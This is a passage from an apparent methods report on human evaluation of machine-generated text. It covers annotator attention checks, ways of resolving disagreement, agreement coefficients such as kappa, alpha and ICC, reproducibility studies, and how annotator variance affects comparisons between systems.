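Researchers also try to catch annotators who are not reading. One common check is to include an item with an obvious right answer, such as a caption that belongs to another image. Another is to measure how long people take, but the times that Mechanical Turk reports are misleading because workers open several tasks at once. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between one submission and the next. The platform reported that one worker averaged 360 seconds per story, but the real figure was 22. Excluding everyone with a median time below 40 seconds removed about 42 per cent of the ratings, and on one of the days it raised the average coherence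 rating of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33.

An effect that large is a reason to choose the cut-off before looking at the results. These checks also predate the wide use of chatbots. A worker could now pass a minimum-time check and most simple attention checks by having a language model rate every story and waiting a minute before submitting.

### When annotators disagree

In the simplest arrangement, annotators rate separately and never confer, as in *AesCanvas*. The researchers can then measure how often annotators disagree, but they learn little about why.

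Discussion can reveal why annotators disagree. Karpinska and colleagues had two of the three teachers discuss the 60 stories on which their ratings had differed most. Before talking, the teachers rated the stories again without seeing their old ratings, and in about 20 per cent of cases one of them contradicted their own earlier rating. Some of the other disagreements arose because one teacher missed a reference that the other understood. In another case, the instructions did not cover slang, which one teacher counted as bad grammar and the other accepted because it suited the prompt. After talking, they agreed on 80 per cent of the stories. The remaining differences came from how strict each teacher was.

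Discussion between two annotators corrects slips and exposes gaps in the instructions. It can also let the more confident one win, and afterwards the two ratings are no longer independent. Researchers who want to report agreement need to keep the ratings from before the discussion.

Some studies use a third person to settle disagreements that remain after two annotators have discussed them. To build an answer key for their survey, Kunilovskaya and colleagues had two people separately record how each of 41 papers had used annotators. The two then discussed their differences, and a third person decided any that remained. Before discussion, the pairs had given the same answer 79.2 per cent of the time. The 72 annotation tasks cost about €6,300 in staff time, or nearly €90 each.

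Having one annotator check another's work takes less effort than having both annotate independently. For the 28 experiments mentioned above, one researcher recorded the details and two others each checked half. This works well for facts the checker can look up, such as how many people took part in an experiment, but less well for ratings from 1 to 5, as with THumB, because the first person's score biases the second person toward it.

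### Averages, votes and weighted annotators

Suppose three annotators rate captions for accuracy as 1 (wrong), 2 (partly right) or 3 (right). Ann and Ben give the stethoscope caption a 3, and Cara gives it a 1. The average is 2.33 and the majority vote is 3. Cara's rating lowers the average, but the average doesn't show that anyone rated the caption wrong, since ratings of 2, 2 and 3 have the same average. Her rating has no effect on the majority vote, and there is no majority when all three ratings differ.

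A third method weights annotators by their estimated accuracy, and here it can side with Cara. The classic version is a model that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It gives each annotator $j$ a set of probabilities $\pi_j(l\mid k)$, the chance that this person answers $l$ when the true label is $k$. If $p_k$ is the share of captions whose true label is $k$, and $l_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s answer for caption $i$, then the probability that the caption's true label $t_i$ is $k$ is

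$$P(t_i=k\mid \text{answers})=\frac{p_k\prod_j \pi_j(l_{ij}\mid k)}{\sum_m p_m\prod_j \pi_j(l_{ij}\mid m)}.$$

Say that Cara is right 90 per cent of the time and Ann and Ben 50 per cent each, that everyone's mistakes fall equally on the two wrong labels, and that the three labels are equally common. The products are then:

| True label | Ann says 3 | Ben says 3 | Cara says 1 | Product | Probability |
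|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.0563 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0031 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 17% |

The model chooses 1, so the three methods give three different answers.

A program can estimate each person's accuracy without being given the true labels. It starts with the majority votes, estimates each person's accuracy against them, uses those accuracies to recalculate the labels, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. The estimates depend on how often each pair of annotators agrees. With the accuracies above, Ann and Ben would give the same answer on 37.5 per cent of captions, but each would match Cara on 47.5 per cent, so the program would estimate that Cara is the most accurate.

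This inference depends on the annotators making their mistakes independently. If Ann and Ben both give high ratings to anything fluent, they will often agree, and the model may rate them as more accurate and give Cara's ratings less weight. The model also needs many answers from each person and a record of who gave each one. Pandita and Welty (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, note that standard evaluations usually lack persistent identifiers for annotators.

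Weighting annotators also assumes that each item has one true label. That is reasonable when they judge whether a nurse is holding a stethoscope, but doubtful when they judge whether a critique is useful, because a lone dissenter may want something different from the critique. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers and found some proposals to weight people by expertise and others to keep the disagreement as information.

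Published evaluations mostly use simpler methods. About 30 per cent of the papers in the survey by Mei and colleagues explain how they handled disagreements. Of these, 38 per cent used a majority vote, 24 per cent averages, and 17 per cent had annotators reach a consensus.

### What published papers report

That survey, *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, gives the most detailed picture of current practice. Mei and colleagues began with 9,172 papers from the main language technology conferences between 2023 and 2025. Keyword searches and a vote among three language models narrowed these to 1,891 that seemed to use human evaluation on longer machine-written texts. They read a sample of 356 from 2024 and 2025 and found that 284 qualified. Five people recorded which of 20 details each paper reported, such as the instructions or the annotators' pay, counting any mention, however brief.

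Half of the papers reported seven details or fewer, and none reported all 20. Nearly all named their criteria, but only about half described the instructions and 29 per cent mentioned pay. The most common number of annotators was three, followed by two. Of the papers with more than one annotator, 51 per cent reported how much the annotators agreed. The number of rated items ranged from 10 to 23,040, and no paper used a *power analysis* to choose that number.

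A power analysis calculates how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. If two systems describe the same images, and the gap between their ratings on an image has a standard deviation $\sigma$, then detecting an average gap of $\delta$ takes about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

images, for an 80 per cent chance of success at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With $\sigma=1$ on a five-point scale, a gap of 0.2 takes 196 images. A study with 170 images, the median number of items in the survey, would have the same chance of detecting a gap of about 0.21, but would probably miss one of 0.1. The formula doesn't allow for the possibility that other annotators would see a different gap.

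The survey covers only the first human evaluation in each paper. For most papers, only one person recorded the details, although a lead researcher rechecked 105 of these papers. Mei and colleagues measured agreement among the readers on just five papers, and they report agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81 per cent in one place and 73 per cent in another. These problems could shift the survey's percentages by several points, but they are unlikely to explain why the typical paper leaves out 13 of 20 details.

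Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to cover more papers. The model matched their answer key about as often as two people matched each other, and it extracted 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers stated how they recruited annotators for 90 per cent of tasks but released the instructions for only 34 per cent. Studies that evaluated models reported less than studies that built datasets. In 2022 the conferences introduced a checklist for authors that covers these details. Reporting was already improving before then, but it improved more slowly afterwards.

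Researchers use the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) to record their criteria, the number of raters, the answers raters can give, and whether raters compare texts or rate them one at a time. Researchers who fill it in before the experiment have to make these decisions early, and they leave a record that others can follow.

### Repeating published evaluations

Without such records, few evaluations can be repeated. Belz and colleagues tried in 2023 as part of ReproHum, a project in which laboratories in several countries rerun human evaluations. They found 177 papers and set aside 61, including any that needed rare specialists or more than $2,000 in payments. Of the other 116, fewer than 5 per cent had enough public information for their experiments to be repeated. The researchers wrote to the authors and received replies covering 39 per cent of the papers. Often the authors had left the university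 where they did the work and had not kept the files. Belz and colleagues eventually had complete details for experiments from 15 of the 116 papers, or 13 per cent.

One group of researchers chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws or mistakes in five. In *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, Thomson and Belz (2024) attribute many such mistakes to steps done by hand, and argue for automating as many of these steps as is practical.

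Attempts to repeat human evaluations have had mixed results. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated a test of a program that finds errors in translations. The new ratings supported the original paper's main claims but differed in places from the original results, despite the same data, interface and guidelines. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, found low reproducibility across the field, for both the scores and the conclusions drawn from them.

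The latest results come from Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. They use a measure called CV\*, which is the standard deviation of a system's scores across the original and repeated runs, as a percentage of their mean, with a correction for small samples. They call values up to about 10 good, values from 10 to 30 medium and higher values poor. The new repetitions covered these six experiments:

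| What annotators judged | Annotators per run | Average CV\* | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most and least informative of four summaries | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which of two texts is closer in meaning to the input | 120 in each repetition | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both repetitions |
| Readability, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning, from 0 to 100 | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
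| Better of two summaries | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one repetition, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Whether a scientific definition contains an error | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

In the readability experiment, the new annotators rated all three systems 0.6 to 0.9 points lower but put them in the same order. Anyone who compared ratings across the two groups would have mistaken a difference between annotators for one between systems. In the experiment on rewritten sentences, the system that originally came first with 90 points came last with 46 in the repetition.

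The two repetitions split on which system wrote the better summaries, but annotators in both saw hardly any difference. The systems' average ranks differed by 0.06 in one repetition and 0.03 in the other.

The experiment on definitions had only two annotators, and a second pair repeated it. The error rates depend on how researchers combine each pair's answers. If a definition counts as wrong only when both annotators find an error, the rates for the three systems are 16, 33 and 67 per cent in the original and 57, 51 and 54 per cent in the repetition. If one annotator's objection is enough, the rates rise to 38, 52 and 86 per cent in the original and 78 per cent for all three systems in the repetition. Under either rule, the first pair found large differences between the systems and the second pair found almost none.

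Belz and colleagues also gave this task to language models, which ranked the systems in the original order. They take this as a sign that the first result is closer to the truth, and suggest that the second pair of annotators may have been unusual. That is plausible, but it depends on the models being good at spotting errors in scientific definitions.

Of the 26 experiments that the project repeated between 2023 and 2025, eight had an average CV\* below 10, thirteen between 10 and 30, and five above 30. Results tended to be more stable with more annotators. Of the 14 experiments with at least seven annotators, 13 had a CV\* below 23. Experiments that asked people to compare outputs averaged 16.4, while those that asked for direct ratings averaged 23.1. The two least stable results came from asking people to count things, such as repetitions or false statements. This may be partly due to the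 measure, because a small change in a count near zero is a large percentage of it.

These patterns are only suggestive, because several of the 26 experiments come from the same papers, and the experiments with many annotators often differed from the rest in other ways, such as offering only two or three possible answers. The project has not yet shown how much adding annotators alone would have improved a particular experiment.

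## What agreement coefficients measure

Repeating a rating experiment with new annotators is impractical for most researchers, so they usually measure how much their existing annotators agree with one another and report a single number. Several such measures exist, and the same ratings can score 0 on one and 1 on another.

### Percent agreement and kappa

*Percent agreement* is the share of items to which two annotators give the same rating. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why it can't be compared across studies. First, chance agreement is higher when there are fewer categories. Two annotators who choose at random between "accept" and "reject" will agree on half the items, but with three options they will agree on a third. Second, chance agreement is higher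 when one category is much more common than the others. If both annotators accept 95 per cent of items at random and reject the rest, they will agree on 90.5 per cent of them, so an observed agreement of 90 per cent would be slightly worse than chance.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e},\qquad A_e=\sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c},$$

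where $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of items that the first and second annotators put in category $c$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything worse.

Suppose two annotators accept or reject 100 captions and agree on 92 of them. Kappa depends heavily on which 92:

| Both accept | Both reject | Only first rejects | Only second rejects | Expected agreement | Kappa |
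|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.887 | 0.29 |
| 46 | 46 | 4 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.84 |

In the first row, each annotator accepts 94 captions and rejects six, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.94^2+0.06^2=0.887$. Perfect agreement would exceed that by only 0.113, and the annotators' actual agreement exceeds it by 0.033.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low value, which some researchers call a paradox. Reliable annotators can tell the categories apart, but high agreement alone doesn't show this, because two people who accepted nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. When one category is rare, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other also gave. Here each annotator rejected six captions, and the other rejected only two of those six. For a study that needs to find bad captions, the kappa of 0.29 is a fairer summary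 than the 92 per cent agreement.

However, the low kappa doesn't prove that the annotators in the first row are less skilled. Two annotators who each have a 95 per cent chance of judging any caption correctly, and who make their mistakes independently, would have a kappa of 0.81 if half the captions were bad, but 0.45 if only one in 20 were. As captioning models improve and bad captions become rarer, kappa can fall even if the annotators are just as accurate.

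A kappa from skewed ratings is also imprecise, because it depends on a small number of rejections. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.65 for the first row and 0.73 to 0.95 for the second. Artstein and Poesio consider such an interval more useful than a test of whether agreement is better than chance, since nobody would rely on ratings whose agreement was only slightly better than chance.

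Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. For three or more, researchers often use *Fleiss's kappa*, which counts the pairs of annotators who agree on each item. If two annotators accept a caption and a third rejects it, one of the three pairs agrees. Unlike Cohen's kappa, Fleiss's kappa estimates chance agreement from all the annotators' pooled ratings, though this usually changes the result very little.

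Both versions suit categories with no order, such as types of error. On a five-point scale, they treat ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted Cohen's kappa lets researchers count some disagreements as worse than others.

### Alpha and the intraclass correlation

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For numerical ratings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole set. Alpha is 0 when two ratings of the same item differ, on average, as much as two ratings picked at random from the whole set.

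Other kinds of data need other definitions of "difference". For unordered categories, every mismatch counts as 1. For ordered ones, the difference between two ratings depends on how many ratings in the set fall between them. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which four people rate 12 items from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if the ratings are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are ordered and 0.849 if they are numerical. It rises because most disagreements are between neighbouring values.

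Seven of the 48 possible ratings in that example are missing. Alpha uses all available pairs of ratings and ignores items that only one person rated, so it suits studies that divide the work among many annotators.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is for numerical ratings. In a crossed design, where every annotator rates every item, it splits the variance of the ratings into three parts: real differences between items ($\sigma_I^2$), steady differences in the annotators' strictness ($\sigma_R^2$), and everything else ($\sigma_E^2$). There are two common versions:

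$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}}=\frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2+\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2},\qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}}=\frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

Both are forms of reliability, but the first counts an annotator's leniency as error and the second ignores it.

Take the two annotators from the start of the report, who gave four captions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 4, 5. Their ratings produce these values:

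| Measure | Data it suits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories, as a first look | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories, two annotators | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (numerical) | Any number of annotators, with or without gaps | 0.71 |
| ICC, agreement | Numerical ratings where leniency matters | 0.77 |
| ICC, consistency | Numerical ratings where leniency does not matter | 1 |

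Leniency matters if a website publishes every caption rated above 3, because the first annotator would approve one caption and the second would approve two. It doesn't matter if the website publishes only the best of the four. Readers can't tell which of these uses the ratings can support if a paper reports "agreement of 0.77" without naming the coefficient.

Kappa, alpha and the ICC all fall when the items are alike, because annotators then have few real differences to detect. Some other indices don't, such as $r_{wg}$, which compares the variance of the ratings with the largest variance that complete disagreement could produce. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had two annotators rate each of 8,617 machine-written texts from 1 to 5. The average $r_{wg}$ was 0.84, and they conclude that the annotations are reliable.

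But the average rating was 4.33, and annotators who rarely go below 4 can't disagree by much. Suppose two annotators each tossed a coin to choose between a 4 and a 5 for every text. Ratings of 4 and 5 have a sixteenth of the variance of ratings of 1 and 5, so the index would be at least 0.94 for every text, while alpha would be about zero. The actual annotators probably did better than coin tosses, but 0.84 on this index doesn't show how well they could tell a good text from a mediocre one.

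### One annotator or the average of several

Averaging $k$ ratings with independent errors divides the error variance by $k$. If one annotator's reliability is $r$, the reliability of the average is therefore

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

This is the *Spearman–Brown formula*, and we can check it against the human ratings in *Vision2Code*, the study of recreated images. Periasami and colleagues report an ICC of 0.753 for one annotator and 0.924 for the average of their four. The formula gives $4\times0.753/(1+3\times0.753)$, which is also 0.924.

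Papers often write these figures as ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,4), where the second number is how many ratings go into each average. The higher figure applies to the averages that Periasami and colleagues compared with their LLM judges. If only one person rates each new image, the expected ICC is 0.753.

With a single-annotator reliability of 0.43, the formula gives 0.60 for two annotators, 0.79 for five and 0.82 for six, so a study would need six annotators to reach 0.8. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the 0.43 that Ghiasvand and colleagues report for their two annotators is an alpha for ordered ratings, not an ICC. It still suggests that the average of two such ratings gives little information about any single pair of critiques.

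The formula assumes that additional annotators are as good as the first ones and that their errors are independent. Its result also applies only to material that varies about as much as the original sample. Suppose real differences between captions have a variance of 3 and the error variance is 1, so that one annotator's reliability is 0.75. If the same annotator rates only captions from the best systems, whose real variance is 0.5, reliability drops to 0.33.

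The target of 0.8 is a convention from content analysis, where Krippendorff developed alpha. He proposed treating values above 0.8 as good, values from 0.67 to 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions, and anything lower as unusable. On Landis and Koch's more lenient scale, from medical statistics, 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial". Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art". The level a study needs depends on how it uses the ratings. Rejecting individual captions requires more reliable ratings than comparing averages over hundreds of captions.

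### Reading low agreement

Evaluations of machine-written text often fall short of the agreement Krippendorff requires for usable data. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) examined 135 papers from 2008 to 2018 that included human evaluation. Only 24 reported agreement, and nine of those used a coefficient that didn't suit their data. The average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62 and the average Cohen's kappa was 0.40.

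Researchers disagree about what agreement coefficients mean. In a talk summarised in *Human Evaluation of NLP Systems (HumEval)* (2021), Lucia Specia divides the causes of disagreement between annotators into problems with the annotators and problems with the task. Annotators may lack training, expertise or motivation, or may be cheating. The task may have poor guidelines or be subjective. Specia considers subjectivity by far the hardest cause to deal with.

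Amidei and colleagues argue that it's unrealistic to expect identical ratings, because two people can hold different but equally valid opinions about whether a text is fluent or useful. They are more interested in whether annotators are consistent relative to each other, and they recommend reporting a correlation alongside the agreement coefficient.

Their best example is a collection of 5,822 image captions that three experts rated from 1 to 4 for correctness. Fleiss's kappa is 0.52, which is too low by Krippendorff's standard, but the average correlation between pairs of experts, measured by the coefficient *gamma*, is 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second was systematically more generous than the first, and the third more generous than the second. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how strict to be, and the experts mostly put the captions in the same order.

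Gamma exaggerates this consistency, however. It looks at every pair of captions and counts how many the two annotators put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$):

$$\gamma=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Gamma drops every pair of captions that either annotator rated equally, and a four-point scale produces many such ties. In the skewed case of the kappa example, where kappa is 0.29, the 100 captions form 4,950 pairs. Only 196 of these have no tie. The annotators ranked 180 of them in the same order and 16 in opposite orders, so gamma is 0.84. Pearson's correlation, which keeps the ties, is 0.29.

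Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that gamma tends to be higher than other correlations, but rely on it in all three case studies. In one, three native English speakers gave yes-or-no fluency ratings to ten questions written for a passage of text. Kappa was below 0.4, while gamma was 1. On a yes-or-no scale, gamma is 1 whenever one annotator rejects everything the other rejects and at least one more item, provided there is also an item they both accept. With ten questions, that could easily happen by chance.

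Amidei and colleagues also quote an objection in principle to using correlation to measure agreement, from a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff. Correlation measures how well one person's ratings predict another's, while agreement requires the ratings to be equal. If a new annotator would give different ratings, other researchers can't reproduce the data, even if the two sets of ratings correlate well.

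Each side is right about a different kind of study. Differences in annotators' strictness cancel out when the same annotators rate every system, but not when different annotators rate different systems. Researchers with numerical ratings can report both the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the ICC, neither of which discards ties. A large gap between the two points to differences in strictness.

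A difference in strictness between annotators doesn't explain every low coefficient. In the photo-critique study, the rank correlation between the two annotators was no higher than their alpha, though it should have been clearly higher if one had simply been stricter. Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute the disagreement to competent critics' differing views of what a photograph needs, which lead them to disagree about whether two critiques make the same point.

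That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't rule out another, which is that the rating criterion was vague. A short human critique might make one point, and a long machine critique might make the same point plus six others. One annotator could rate the pair as similar because of the shared point, and the other could rate it as different because of the additional six, even if they had the same opinion of the photograph. The annotators came within one point of each other on 85.4 per cent of pairs for Qwen3.5-397B but only 62.0 per cent for Qwen2-VL-7B. Either explanation could account for this difference, and there were only 50 pairs per model.

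Asking annotators to rate some items again later would help separate the causes of disagreement, because people with firm opinions should repeat their ratings more consistently than careless annotators. If the criterion is vague, clearer instructions should raise agreement. Amidei and colleagues repeatedly revised the guidelines in their own pilot study, but some disagreement remained.

### Keeping disagreement as data

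If raters' differences of opinion are real, averaging their scores loses information. A critique that half of readers rate 5 and half rate 1 has the same average as one that everybody rates 3, but a developer might want to offer the first only to the readers who like it and improve the second. Amidei and colleagues warn that pushing annotators towards identical answers could lead developers to ignore real variation in how people use and understand language.

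This argument is much weaker for questions of fact, such as whether the nurse is holding a stethoscope. Artstein and Poesio argue more generally that when annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are mistaken or the rating scheme doesn't fit the material. They don't allow for questions with several right answers, but mistakes are hard to rule out in a small study. With only two annotators, a 5 and a 1 could mean that readers in general are divided or that one annotator misread a sentence. Measuring how divided readers are takes many annotators per item.

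The pattern of disagreement can matter more than the amount. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which programs learned from annotated data. The programs could learn successfully from very noisy labels if the disagreements were random, because random noise has no pattern to learn. When the disagreements followed a pattern, even labels with high agreement caused problems. Researchers can distinguish these cases using the individual ratings, but not from an agreement coefficient alone. Publishing those ratings with an anonymous code for each annotator takes almost no effort and lets others look for such patterns, even if the original study uses only averages.

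### Limits of high agreement

Annotators can agree closely while making the same mistake, such as rating confident prose as accurate. Artstein and Poesio compare them to witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong about what they saw. Agreement between people with opposite tendencies is better evidence. In another of their comparisons, a tip to buy a stock is more convincing from an optimist and a pessimist than from two optimists.

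The choice of annotators can also raise agreement in ways other researchers can't reproduce. Long-term collaborators may agree because they know the study's purpose, even where strangers given the same written instructions would disagree. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff recommends using at least three annotators, choosing them by stated rules, fixing the instructions in advance and having everyone work independently. Agreement measured after annotators have discussed their ratings doesn't meet the last condition.

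Many projects have several annotators rate a small subset of items and one annotator rate each remaining item. The coefficient from the subset applies to the rest only if the subset has the same mix of easy and hard items and the annotators keep to the same standard as they get tired or gain experience. It must also be the coefficient for a single annotator's ratings, not for an average, because each remaining item has only one rating.

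The subset may need to be large if one category is rare. Krippendorff recommends that every category appear often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If annotators accept half the captions and reject half, 20 captions are enough. If they reject one in 20, two annotators rejecting at random at that rate would both reject only one caption in 400, so the subset would need about 2,000 captions, which is more than most studies rate in total.

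## What goes wrong when few annotators rate many items

An agreement coefficient describes single ratings, or the average of a few ratings of one item. Comparisons between systems usually depend on the average of all the ratings of each system's descriptions. Random disagreement mostly cancels out over 1,000 ratings, so this average can look precise even when agreement is poor. But if two people gave all 1,000 ratings, the average still depends on which two people they were, and having them rate more items doesn't change that.

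### The error of a system's average

Suppose $K$ annotators all rate the same $N$ descriptions by one system. Annotator $j$'s rating of item $i$ is the sum of four parts:

$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+r_j+e_{ij}.$$

$\mu$ is the average rating the system would get from all possible annotators on all possible inputs. The item effect $a_i$ is how much better or worse description $i$ is than the system's usual output, and $r_j$ is the leniency of annotator $j$. The residual $e_{ij}$ is everything else, including misreadings and the annotator's personal opinion of that description. The variances of these three effects, $\sigma_I^2$, $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, also appear in the intraclass correlation.

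Averaging all the ratings gives

$$\bar y=\mu+\frac1N\sum_i a_i+\frac1K\sum_j r_j+\frac1{NK}\sum_{i,j}e_{ij}.$$

The average of $n$ independent values has $1/n$ of the variance of a single value. This average contains $N$ item effects, $K$ annotator effects and $NK$ residuals, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_I^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{NK}.$$

The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the study's average and $\mu$. Adding items shrinks the first and last terms, but only adding annotators shrinks the middle one.

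In an invented example with a five-point scale, the variance is 0.5 for items, 0.1 for annotators and 0.6 for the residual. The annotator variance means that annotators typically differ from the average leniency by about a third of a point. If two annotators each rate the same 500 items, the three sources contribute 0.001, 0.05 and 0.0006 to the variance of the mean rating, which gives a standard error of 0.23. Annotators account for 97 per cent of that variance, so even a million items would only reduce the standard error to 0.22.

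A researcher who treats the 1,000 ratings as independent divides the total variance of 1.2 by 1,000 and gets a standard error of 0.035. That would be correct if 1,000 people had each rated one different item. The table shows other ways to spend the same 1,000 ratings:

| Annotators | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The same 500 for both | 0.227 |
| 2 | 500 different ones each | 0.226 |
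| 10 | The same 100 for all | 0.125 |
| 10 | 100 different ones each | 0.105 |
| 50 | 20 different ones each | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 1 different one each | 0.035 |

Going from two annotators to ten roughly halves the error. Giving annotators different items reduces it much less, and makes little difference with only two annotators.

These figures depend on the annotator variance, which might be smaller for well-trained people with precise criteria. If that variance were 0.01, so that leniency typically varied by a tenth of a point, the standard error for two annotators with 500 items would be 0.08, still more than twice what the independent calculation gives.

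### When the same people rate every system

Most studies compare systems, and the difference between two systems' average ratings can be more precise than either average. In *AesCanvas*, for example, both annotators rated the critiques by all five systems. A strict annotator therefore lowers every system's average by the same amount, and the strictness cancels when researchers subtract one average from another.

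A preference for one system's style doesn't cancel. In this invented example, system A writes long descriptions and system B writes short ones:

| | System A | System B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible annotators | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Ann, half a point stricter on everything | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Ben, who prefers short descriptions | 3.3 | 3.6 | −0.3 |

Ann's strictness doesn't affect the gap, but Ben's taste reverses it. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) work out which sources of variance remain in each of many designs for psychology experiments where participants respond to a sample of stimuli, such as faces or words. When every participant sees every stimulus in both conditions, differences in participants' average responses cancel out, but differences in how they react to the two conditions remain. Here, the annotators are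 the participants, the images are the stimuli, and the systems are the conditions.

The formula for one system's average also works for the gap between two systems. For each image and annotator, subtract B's rating from A's. The variance of the average gap is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\tau_I^2}{N}+\frac{\tau_R^2}{K}+\frac{\tau_E^2}{NK},$$

where $\tau_I^2$ is how much A's true lead varies between images, $\tau_R^2$ is how much annotators vary in their preference for A over B, and $\tau_E^2$ is the residual variance of the gaps.

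Suppose these variances are 0.6, 0.04 and 1.2, so that annotators' preferences typically differ from the average by 0.2 points. With two annotators and 500 images, the standard error of the gap is 0.15, and preferences account for most of it. If one pair of annotators had rated system A and a different pair had rated system B, leniency would no longer cancel. With the variances from the first example, the standard error would then be 0.32.

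Treating the 1,000 gaps as independent gives a standard error of only 0.043. A researcher who did this would find a "significant" difference between two equally good systems more than half the time.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, used real ratings to estimate how often this happens. They had 60 crowd workers judge four systems' summaries and human-written summaries of 100 news articles. Three workers rated each summary, and each worker saw only five articles. Steen and Markert fitted a statistical model to the ratings that accounted for how much workers varied in harshness and in which systems they preferred, then used it to generate artificial ratings for systems of equal quality.

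When the same three annotators rated all 100 articles, standard tests gave a significant difference in about 40 per cent of trials, instead of the expected 5 per cent. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about three points too high. Trained experts may have more similar tastes than crowd workers, which would reduce false positives.

The same study shows how well averages can work when there are many annotators. Agreement between workers was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18 to 0.43, depending on the criterion and on whether they rated or ranked the summaries. Yet when Steen and Markert repeatedly split the data into halves that shared no workers or articles, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.91 to 0.98. With only five sets of summaries, one very good or very bad set can greatly raise such a correlation, but the result still shows that poor agreement on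 single items needn't prevent a stable comparison.

Readers often can't tell how many annotators did the rating. A paper that reports 100 summaries with three ratings each may have used three annotators or 300. Steen and Markert found that only 26 of 95 summary evaluations fully described who rated what, and in almost all of those, a few annotators had judged everything.

### One annotator per language

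*Audio description* is a spoken account of what happens on screen, for viewers who are blind or have low vision. Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026), in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, compared professional scripts for five films with scripts from two AI systems, one using GPT-4o and the other smaller Qwen models. One professional audio describer rated 720 German descriptions, and another rated 720 Italian ones. They gave each description one to five stars and marked its errors, without knowing who or what had written it.

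| Source | German stars | Italian stars | German errors per description | Italian errors per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The Italian annotator never gave five stars, even to the professional scripts. The Italian descriptions may have been worse, or the annotator may have been stricter. With only one annotator per language, there is no way to separate the annotator's strictness from the quality of that language's descriptions, even with 7,200 descriptions instead of 720.

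Rios and colleagues acknowledge this, but they suggest that the models really did have more trouble with Italian. Their evidence is that fairly objective errors, such as bad grammar and English-sounding phrases, differed more between the languages than other errors did. The human scripts provide another check, because professionals wrote them in both languages. The Italian annotator marked about three times as many errors per description as the German annotator did in the human scripts, and about 2.4 times as many in GPT-4o's descriptions. If strictness multiplies the number of errors a person marks, it could explain the whole difference in the models' totals. If it adds a fixed number of errors to each description, the models did do worse in Italian, because their error counts rose by much more than the counts for the human scripts.

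Both annotators also rated some descriptions twice, and their first and second star ratings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 for Italian and 0.80 for German. Each annotator was therefore fairly consistent, but either could still have been unusually strict, since a person who always takes off an extra star is also consistent.

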